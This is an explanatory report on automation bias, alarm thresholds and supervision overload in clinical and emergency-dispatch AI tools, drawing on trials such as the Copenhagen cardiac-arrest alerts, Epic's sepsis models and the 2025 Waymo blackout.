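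*Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System* reports a Korean trial by Ahn, Park and colleagues with more experienced participants. They randomly assigned 118 physicians who had worked in an emergency department in the previous three years to diagnose three vignettes with or without AI suggestions. Reviewers scored the appropriateness of the diagnoses at 4.07 out of 5 with the suggestions and 3.99 without them, a very small gain. Physicians who saw the suggestions agreed with them more often than those who did not.

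That agreement could reflect good judgment or blind trust. Four emergency specialists had checked the suggestions beforehand and found nearly all of them consistent with guidelines or clinically valid, so the physicians had almost no wrong advice to reject. Such a trial can show a hospital that the tool helps slightly when it is right, but not what happens when it is wrong. The physicians also did not have to work in the conditions of a real emergency department. Van Zyl cites reviews that found automation bias more common under time pressure.

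### What happened in working clinics

Research in real clinics is more reassuring. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check the work of clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. A 2025 study of about 40,000 visits linked an almost identical tool to more complete records, better adherence to clinical standards, and fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients fared better.

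Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without a tool that ran on GPT-4o. The tool read the officer's notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its suggestions. They called patients after 3 and 14 days to ask whether treatment had failed, for example because symptoms persisted and the patient had sought care again. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

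Records, diagnoses and treatment plans were better with the tool, and reviewers attributed no serious harm to it. There were 14 deaths or hospitalizations among patients treated with the tool and 17 among the others, too few to rule out a rare danger. The researchers estimated that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

The researchers also had a panel of family physicians review 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red signal. The panel rated the advice mostly or definitely appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel considered their decision unjustified in 716. In at least 634 of those 716 cases, the panel had rated the advice appropriate. Officers' failure to fully follow good advice was therefore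 probably a more common problem than bad advice, just as dispatchers have ignored correct alerts.

In experiments, doctors have also failed to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Rarely changing one's mind protects a person from bad advice, but it also limits how much they gain when the advice is good.

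*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a Chinese trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Some patients described their symptoms to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, who spent about 15 seconds reading the chatbot's report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with the chatbot and 4.4 without it. To check whether doctors were copying the report into their notes, the researchers trained a program to detect from the notes whether the chatbot had been involved. The program did little better than chance, which the researchers considered compelling evidence against direct copying.

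The result makes widespread, wholesale copying of the chatbot unlikely, but it does not rule out occasional copying. The chatbot and the specialist gave the same or a similar diagnosis in about two thirds of the cases examined and disagreed in at most 5.7 percent. In the rest, the doctor had written nothing to compare. When both would reach the same diagnosis anyway, copying leaves no trace in the notes. The overall pattern would also hardly change if a few doctors copied a few dangerous errors.

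The strongest reassuring evidence comes from mammography, which also produced the most alarming experiment. Sánchez summarizes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two people. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with the usual method. The trial also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which the readers had missed. If radiologists had often overlooked cancers that the software did not flag, this number should have risen. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

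### Why experiments and clinics give different results

Errors planted in experiments are far more common than real ones. The software was wrong in 30 percent of its suggestions in the 2023 mammography experiment and in half the cases for Qazi's flawed-advice group. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined cases with and without AI. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3 percent. Even if every wrong prediction had misled a pathologist, the harm would have been smaller than the benefit, because pathologists corrected a wrong diagnosis in 9.1 percent of readings.

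Staff may be more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when errors are rare. A radiologist who sees a mistake in every third case has good reason to stay suspicious, but a pathologist who sees one in 44 may stop looking for them. Experiments could therefore overestimate how often staff see wrong suggestions in real work and underestimate how likely they are to follow any one of them.

In real practice, clinicians can also question the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague. In a vignette study, the AI advice may be the only new information they get. As the Spanish trial showed, when software makes an error of its own, staff might have made the same error without it. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot, depending on how the researchers write them.

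Field trials can also miss harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the Kenyan tool gave dangerous advice in 1 percent of visits, that officers followed half of it, and that this caused treatment to fail for one in ten of those patients. That would add two or three failures among 4,693 patients, far too few to notice next to the roughly 100 that occurred. A trial can therefore show that a tool is safe on average in its usual setting while revealing little about its worst mistakes.

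The Kenyan trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, and the Chinese trial took place in outpatient clinics. Neither tested what happens when cases become unfamiliar and the software's error rate rises. A hospital preparing for a crisis needs the experiments to estimate how staff respond to an error, and field data to estimate how many errors staff will see.

### The break-even point

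These two estimates can be combined in a short calculation. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any study. Suppose that staff decide correctly 95 percent of the time when the software's advice is correct, 45 percent of the time when it is wrong, and 80 percent of the time when they work alone. If *p* is the share of advice that is correct, staff with the software are right this often:

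0.95 × *p* + 0.45 × (1 − *p*) = 0.45 + 0.50 × *p*

This is higher than 0.80 only if *p* is above 0.70, so the tool helps only when more than 70 percent of its advice is correct.

| Share of advice that is correct | Staff with the software | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 75% | 80% |

On an ordinary day, when 90 percent of the tool's advice is correct, staff who use it make half as many wrong decisions. In a crisis with unfamiliar cases, only 60 percent of the advice might be correct, and the same staff would do better without the tool. They would have no obvious reason to switch it off, because most of its advice would still be correct.

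In general, the break-even point is (*u* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*), where *u* is accuracy without the software, *w* is accuracy with wrong advice and *c* is accuracy with correct advice. A study without an unaided group does not measure *u*, so readers cannot calculate the break-even point from its results.

Unfamiliar cases may also be harder for people. If staff working without the software were right only 70 percent of the time during the crisis, the break-even point would fall to 50 percent, and software that gave correct advice 60 percent of the time would still help. A hospital should therefore test its staff on unusual cases with and without the software before deciding when to switch it off.

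The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it is best to repeat it for emergencies alone. A program could be right in 90 percent of all cases but in only 60 percent of emergencies. With the same staff figures, that program would improve decisions overall but make staff miss 25 percent of emergencies instead of 20 percent.

### Explanations, warnings and training

Sellers often propose explanations as a safeguard, on the theory that staff can spot a wrong answer by reading the reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 real cases. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists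 who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The other two formats brought no statistically significant gain.

It is unclear whether step-by-step reasoning helped because radiologists caught more errors. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4 percent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent with a single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75 percent when it gave a single diagnosis. Among cases where all formats were right or all were wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage, although another analysis that adjusted for correctness still favored it. The ranked list did the most harm. Radiologists adopted its first answer in 63 to 80 percent of cases where that answer was wrong, perhaps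 because a list of alternatives suggests that someone has already considered them.

Other results also count against relying on explanations. In the Ohio State experiment, data that contradicted the prediction did not prevent the collapse in performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations did not remove the effect.

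Warning doctors about a particular answer looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians, who judged six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the vignettes contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, plus a score and a traffic light rating each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, although the true effect could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

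The method depends on the three models noticing the mistake. They may notice an error planted by a researcher more easily than one made by another model, because models can miss the same things. For example, all six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested had trouble with the same asthma case. A green light on a shared mistake could make staff more confident in it. The trial also gave physicians both kinds of information together, so it does not show which one helped.

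Software can also withhold advice when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased the number of missed cases. That may be a bad trade for emergency triage. Staff may take the lack of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong, so a program that withholds advice should at least display "not assessed".

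Wrong advice still influenced Qazi's physicians after they were trained in AI, although the trial had no untrained group and so cannot show how much the course helped. Training in the medical task may matter more. The advanced residents in the breast-imaging experiment resisted wrong estimates almost completely, but they also had more years of general experience. If they resisted because they could judge the cases themselves, a hospital should be careful about giving a triage tool to its newest staff to make up for their inexperience, since they would be the least able to reject wrong advice even though they would gain the most from correct advice.

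### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have staff record their own decision before the software shows its advice. If the two disagree, staff have a reason to look again. This might also reduce errors of omission, because staff examine the patient before they know whether the software has flagged anything. Liu and colleagues describe a teaching method in which trainees must state their own reasoning before they review the AI's recommendation.

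There is little evidence that it matters whether doctors see AI advice before or after forming their own opinion. *AI Consilium* summarizes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues that tested both orders. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so seeing the advice first did not cancel the benefit. The Kenyan tool is somewhat like a second opinion, because it responds to what the clinical officer has already written. Officers using it were more likely to disregard sound advice than to accept bad advice, but without a comparison with officers who saw the advice first, it is unclear whether the order was the reason.

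The method also takes time, because staff must do the whole assessment themselves. A doctor choosing a treatment can reasonably do this, but it is difficult for a dispatcher handling a call about someone who has stopped breathing. A dispatch center could use the method for decisions that can safely wait a minute, such as sending a caller to a nurse line. For the most urgent calls, it could let the software upgrade a call at once but require a dispatcher's own assessment before any downgrade. Wrong advice would then lead to an unnecessary ambulance more often than a missed emergency.

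### Loss of skill

All these remedies depend on staff who can still do the task themselves. In colonoscopy, software that marks possible growths on the screen helps doctors while it is running. Sánchez cites a randomized trial of 685 patients in which doctors using the software found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 percent of patients, compared with 40.4 percent without it. But a 2025 study found that after doctors had used such software routinely, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of patients when working without it, down from 28.4 percent before it was introduced.

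The fall of six percentage points means that doctors working without the software found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients than before. The study does not prove that the software caused the decline, because it compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have had a heavier workload in the second period. The study also measured adenomas found, not later cancers, and it cannot show whether the skill returns with practice. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation. This is one study of one visual task, and telephone triage may be different.

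Liu and colleagues describe a related danger for trainees, who may never acquire a skill if they use AI from the beginning. The colonoscopy study cannot test this, because its doctors learned the procedure before they had the software.

Loss of skill can also make a tool look better than it is. In the illustrative calculation, staff were right 80 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent of the time with a tool whose advice was 60 percent correct. If years of reliance lowered their unaided accuracy to 74 percent while their accuracy with the tool stayed at 75 percent, the tool would appear to help, although patients would be worse off than before the hospital bought it. A hospital can guard against this by testing its staff without the software before introducing it, repeating the test regularly on comparable cases, and always including the original result in the comparison.

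## Setting alarms that staff will act on

An alarm interrupts staff who are busy with something else, and it helps a patient only if they then do something they would not have done anyway. The choice of threshold also affects whether staff act, because those who get many false alarms may stop responding to any alarms, a problem called alarm fatigue.

### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's ambulance service tested such an alarm between September 2018 and December 2019. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes software that monitors emergency calls and estimates every second how likely the patient's heart is to have stopped. When the estimate passes a threshold, a conspicuous message can appear on the dispatcher's screen. Dispatchers, most of them nurses, could ignore the message, but if they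 followed it, they had to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

The software caught 85.0 percent of 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests, while dispatchers caught 77.5 percent. To test whether its alerts helped, the researchers showed them to dispatchers in a random half of the flagged calls and hid them in the rest. Dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 arrests (93.1 percent) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In both groups, they took about 1.7 minutes to recognize an arrest and gave resuscitation instructions about equally often.

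Both percentages are well above 77.5 because this comparison covered only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers found most of those without help. The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but the largest possible gain from 90.5 percent was 9.5. A simple calculation from the published counts gives a range from about 2 points worse to 7 points better. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The trial does not validate the software, although *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) cites the same two percentages as validation.

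Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests when the alert was on their screens and another 32 when it was hidden. If they had seen and acted on every alert, they would have recognized all 54, and the arrests they did recognize would have been caught about 20 seconds sooner.

Blomberg and colleagues think that dispatchers needed more training to trust the alerts. Dispatchers more likely distrusted the alerts because most were wrong than because there were too many. They saw 2,581 in 16 months, or about five a day for the whole center. The same dispatchers worked in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts what to listen for, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. The software also missed a quarter of all calls because its server was too small.

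### How many alarms were real

The software processed 169,049 calls. Its sensitivity of 85.0 percent and specificity of 97.4 percent give approximately the following numbers:

| | Cardiac arrest | No arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 943 | 4,370 | 5,313 |
| No alarm | 167 | 163,569 | 163,736 |
| Total | 1,110 | 167,939 | 169,049 |

The paper's rates imply that 943 of the software's 5,313 alarms were real, a positive predictive value of about 18 percent. The paper also reports a higher total of 5,847 flagged calls, but with either total roughly one alarm in six is real. When dispatchers took a call for a cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8 percent of the time. Most of the software's alarms were false despite its high specificity because only one call in 152 was an arrest.

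In nearly two thirds of the false alarms, dispatchers had sent the full response anyway, presumably because the patient sounded very ill, so acting on those alarms would not have added any responses. Acting on the rest would have added 1,519 full responses, about 28 for each of the 54 additional arrests, and raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7 percent.

### Moving the threshold

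The next table gives estimated results for other thresholds. The estimates assume that the software's scores for arrests and for other calls form two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the 85 percent row matches the trial. Real scores will differ somewhat.

| Arrests caught | Arrests missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Extra false alarms per extra arrest caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
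| 70% | 333 | 1,180 | 40% | – |
| 85% | 167 | 4,370 | 18% | 19 |
| 90% | 111 | 7,500 | 12% | 57 |
| 95% | 56 | 15,300 | 6% | 140 |

As the threshold is lowered, each additional arrest caught adds more false alarms than the one before. A center should keep lowering the threshold as long as the number in the last column is smaller than the number of false alarms it would accept to catch one more arrest. It should choose the 85 percent setting if it would accept 50, and the 90 percent setting if it would accept 100.

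The number of false alarms a center should accept per arrest depends on how many ambulances are free. When several crews are waiting at their stations, a needless trip uses some fuel and an hour of their time. When every crew is out, the same trip makes another patient wait, perhaps one with a stroke. If the center would then accept only 15 false alarms per arrest, the best choice in the table is the 70 percent setting, which misses twice as many arrests as the 85 percent setting.

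Few dispatchers would be comfortable with that, but they may not have to accept it, because an alarm doesn't have to send an ambulance. It could instead prompt the dispatcher to ask again whether the patient is breathing normally and, if not, to start resuscitation instructions. Copenhagen's instructions did not include this intermediate step. Asking takes a few seconds even in a crisis, so a center could set a low threshold for the question and a higher one for the ambulance.

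Protocols that people follow involve the same trade-off. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of English call handlers, concluded that adding more trigger terms to their protocol would send more ambulances to patients who were not in cardiac arrest and harm the service as a whole.

Alarm fatigue can mean that staff act on fewer arrests at a more sensitive setting. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff act on 60 percent of alarms at the setting that detects 85 percent of arrests, but on 90 percent at the setting that detects 70 percent, where far more of the alarms are real. Staff would then act on 0.85 × 0.60 = 51 percent of arrests at the more sensitive setting and 0.70 × 0.90 = 63 percent at the less sensitive one. A center can check for this effect only by recording what staff do after each alarm.

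### Choosing between waiting patients

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of software made for ambulance shortages. The trial covered 1,245 situations in which an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The software calculates a risk score for each patient from the nurse's notes and the answers to standard questions, not from the call audio. In a random half of the situations, the dispatcher could see which patient had the highest score.

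The researchers judged each choice by vital signs measured later, mostly by the ambulance crew. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient in 68.3 percent of situations with the software and 62.5 percent without it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7 percent of the time. Dispatchers followed the software in 81 percent of cases, and the researchers estimate that following it every time would have raised the 68.3 percent to 72.2 percent.

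The gain is modest and uncertain. The trial stopped before reaching its planned 1,500 situations because the results had to go into a doctoral thesis. Some vital signs were missing, and whether the result is statistically significant can depend on the random numbers used to fill them in. More situations ended up in the group with the software than in the other group, possibly because some dispatchers tried again when the software showed them nothing.

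Still, these dispatchers took the software's advice far more readily than one would expect from the Copenhagen results. One likely reason is that the ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway, so following the advice required no extra trip. They also requested the comparison by pressing a button, whereas the Copenhagen alert interrupted dispatchers. The software marked each suggestion as high or low confidence, but dispatchers followed both kinds about equally often, although the high-confidence ones were right more often.

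### Call-listening software since the trial

No later randomized trial of call-listening software seems to exist. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched for studies up to August 2026 and found 18, but only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials were randomized. They rated the Swedish trial at high risk of bias and had some concerns about bias in the Copenhagen trial.

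Software has hardly become more accurate at recognizing cardiac arrest. In two later evaluations that Lee and colleagues summarize, software already in use caught 86 and 84.5 percent of arrests. In the first, it recognized an arrest after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. In the second, 17.1 percent of its alarms were for real arrests, almost the same as in the trial. It often missed arrests when callers described the symptoms misleadingly, said the patient was breathing normally, or did not speak the language well. Dispatchers probably struggle with those calls too, so the software often fails when they most need help.

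Researchers have also tested software on stroke calls, because call-takers miss strokes more often. *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls* reports that software caught 63.0 percent of strokes in Danish calls, while call-takers caught 52.7 percent. The software's alarms were also more often correct (24.9 against 17.1 percent). But this comparison used past calls, and the Copenhagen trial shows that such an advantage may make little difference once dispatchers receive the alerts.

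*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian model that combines a transcript of the call with the patient's hospital records and prescriptions. The model had a sensitivity of 81.0 percent and a specificity of 79.6 percent on test calls, 23 percent of which concerned a stroke. Strokes are much rarer in practice. The dispatch center in Bergen handles about 56,000 medical calls a year, and the study counted 831 stroke patients whom the center had assessed first over two years. That is about 415 a year, or less than 1 percent of calls. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would raise about 340 true alarms and 11,300 false ones a year, so only about 3 percent of its alarms would be real. Iversen and colleagues have not yet tuned the alarm threshold, and this calculation suggests that they will have to raise it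 considerably.

### Sepsis alarms in hospitals

Hospitals have much more experience with alarms for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics can save lives, but the first signs are easy to mistake for something else. Epic, a large American seller of electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

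*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, which means that if one picks a random patient who develops sepsis and a random patient who doesn't, the model has a 63 percent chance of giving the first a higher score. Random scoring would have a 50 percent chance. Epic had reported much better results, partly because it had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when. One of the study's researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition of sepsis (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

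The model also relied on signs that staff already suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. An alarm adds little after a doctor has ordered a blood culture. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases with all the data, but in only 53 percent with data from before that order.

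Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four American health systems. The new version's area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the old version at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model detected 60 percent of sepsis cases. At that setting, 13 to 26 percent of the patients flagged by the new version developed sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old version.

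The score needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40 percent of its cases. The model's scores in the first hour are also unreliable without a blood count. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis patients met the definition within that hour and had no blood count. The study had to exclude them, and a hospital cannot rely on the alarm for such patients.

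The number of false alarms for each true one also depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual scores, because the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes and one patient can trigger many alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods for the version without local tuning, using 31,951 stays in a Boston-area hospital group. There were 6 false alarms for each true one when each stay was counted once, and 24 when every score was counted, as staff would experience them. The area under the curve was 0.86 by stay and 0.62 by score.

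Many hospitals therefore mute the alarm for some hours after it has sounded. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alarms. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often have false alarms earlier, and muting after a false alarm can silence a true one hours later. A hospital could let a muted alarm sound if the score rises sharply, but it would have to test that rule too.

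### Did the alarm save lives?

Even a good alarm may prevent only a few deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 patients develop sepsis and 100 of them would die without the alarm. The alarm detects 600 cases, but staff have already started treating half of those patients. They act on the alarm for 150 of the other 300, and earlier treatment saves one in 20 of those 150. Deaths fall from 100 to between 92 and 93. A trial would need about 24,000 sepsis patients in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If 3 percent of hospital stays involve sepsis, the trial would have to cover more than 1.5 million stays.

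Most hospitals instead compare death rates before and after they introduce an alarm. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19 percent lower with alarms. These comparisons can mislead because sepsis care was often improving anyway. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of 718,000 patients in the English health service, found that the odds of death fell by 5 to 12 percent after hospital groups introduced sepsis screening. After adjustment for earlier trends, the fall was statistically significant in only two of the three groups with a screening tool.

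An alarm can also change who counts as a sepsis patient. The usual research definition requires that staff have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alarm prompts them to do both. Patients with mild infections may then be counted, which lowers the death rate among "sepsis patients" even if the alarm saved no lives. Wong and colleagues checked for this in their study and found no change in the number of sepsis cases.

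The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors, has the most favorable results of any single system. A 2022 study at several hospitals found fewer sepsis deaths, shorter organ failure and earlier antibiotics. The October 2026 commentary calls this study a trial and describes the clinicians' part in the design as a major reason for the better results. But it was a cohort study, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, so patients were not randomly assigned. Staff may answer an alarm faster when the ward is quiet or the patient is obviously ill, and such differences can affect survival regardless of the software. At one hospital, TREWS also replaced an older pop-up alarm with fixed rules, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*.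 A before-and-after comparison there would measure the new alarm against the old one rather than against no alarm.

Randomized trials avoid these problems, but smaller ones have to measure outcomes that are easier to change than deaths. In a trial at a Thai emergency department, 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with an alarm and about 60 percent without it. The protocol *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes a trial large enough to study deaths, with 65,250 planned patients. The software runs on 45 wards from the start, but its alarms stay hidden on each ward until they are switched on, five wards at a time, in random order. A hospital group that intends to introduce an alarm everywhere can do the same at little extra cost, because it has to choose where to start anyway.

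### Steps for setting up an alarm

1. Run the software with its alarms hidden for several weeks, and compare them with what happened to the patients. Count every alarm that staff would have seen, including repeats, and record how often staff had already acted.

2. Choose the threshold from the costs. Write down how many false alarms the service will accept to catch one more real case, and have the people who answer the alarms take part in the decision. Do this once for ordinary days and once for shortages, and name the person who may switch between the two settings.

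3. Calculate the workload. At the 60 percent setting, Emory's figures imply about 75 newly flagged patients a day across six hospitals. At ten minutes each, that is more than 12 hours of work. If nobody has those hours, raise the threshold or find the staff before the alarm goes live.

4. Name who must respond and how fast. In the 45-ward trial, the alarm goes to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a doctor must acknowledge it. The deadline should follow from the warning time. At Emory, half of the true alarms came less than 1.9 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis, so a two-hour deadline would be too late for half of them. If nobody answers in time, the alarm should go to a second named person.

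5. Count the alarms that staff ignore, by ward and by shift. At one American health system, staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alarms in 2023, which the commentary attributes to workload and alarm fatigue as much as to the model. A click on "acknowledge" is weak evidence, because it may only clear the screen. Record what followed, such as a question to the caller, a blood test or an ambulance.

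6. Review true alarms that staff ignored and false alarms that they obeyed. In Copenhagen, the first group would include the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed with the alert on their screens, and the recordings might reveal whether they overlooked it or disbelieved it. For the second group, find out whether a patient received needless antibiotics or another caller waited longer, and whether staff followed the alarm against their own better judgment. A service that reviews only ignored true alarms will teach its staff to obey every alarm, and one that reviews only obeyed false alarms will teach them to distrust all of them.

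7. Use an outside record to look for emergencies that raised no alarm. Blomberg and colleagues found theirs by matching calls to the national cardiac arrest registry.

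## Deciding what the system does when nobody can supervise it

Many automated systems refer difficult decisions to a person, which works only while someone is free to answer. On the evening of December 20, 2025, so many driverless taxis in San Francisco needed a person's decision that their supervisors could not keep up. Automated systems in a hospital could overwhelm their supervisors in the same way.

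### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a question to a remote assistant and may use or reject the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these assistants neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

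Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the blackout. Waymo (2026) later told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. their requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers came late, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for them. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

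The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 1,593 stalled cars, but that would be nearly twice as many as were in the area.

The stalled cars also delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests from its cars, so the backup channel failed together with the main one.

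Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a safeguard when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Each request was reasonable on its own, but all the cars depended on the same small group of people, and the blackout prompted all the cars to send requests at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. London's ambulance software had also mostly worked as its designers intended.

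In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith adds that a company can make such a backlog worse by managing it badly. Some of the taxis were blocking others. If assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend time on a car that cannot move until someone frees the one in front.

At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo apologized and described its changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. The company also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representatives would not say how many people it had added. They also would not commit to connecting the fire department's "avoid the area" notices to the cars' software.

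California has since set some requirements itself. Under rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message.

Waymo's changes address the cause of the December backlog, but an earthquake could also take down the phone networks, leaving cars unable to reach any assistant. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for such failures.

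By November 2026 Waymo had also suspended its Bay Area service ahead of a forecast storm, a week after several cars stalled in heavy rain, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A taxi company can do this because its cars can wait in a depot and most passengers can travel another way or stay at home, but intensive-care patients still need treatment during a storm.

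### The same overload in a hospital

Suppose, with invented figures, that software adjusts the treatment of 200 patients and asks a supervisor to approve one change per patient every two hours. Each request takes a supervisor two minutes, and four supervisors are on duty.

- Requests: 200 / 2 = 100 an hour
- Work: 100 × 2 = 200 minutes an hour
- Time available: 4 × 60 = 240 minutes an hour
- Share of time in use: 200 / 240 = 83 percent

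Requests do not arrive evenly, so some have to wait even though the supervisors seem to have time to spare overall. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 2 minutes. The average wait rises to about 5 minutes with 10 percent more requests. With 20 percent more, the work fills all the available time and the queue tends to keep growing.

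At five times the usual rate, 500 requests arrive in an hour. The supervisors can answer 120, so the backlog grows by 380 every hour. If they answer requests in order, a request that arrives at the end of the first hour will wait more than three hours. Even if the surge ends then, clearing the backlog will take 19 hours, because the supervisors can answer only 20 more requests an hour than arrive on an ordinary day. Keeping up with the surge would take 17 supervisors.

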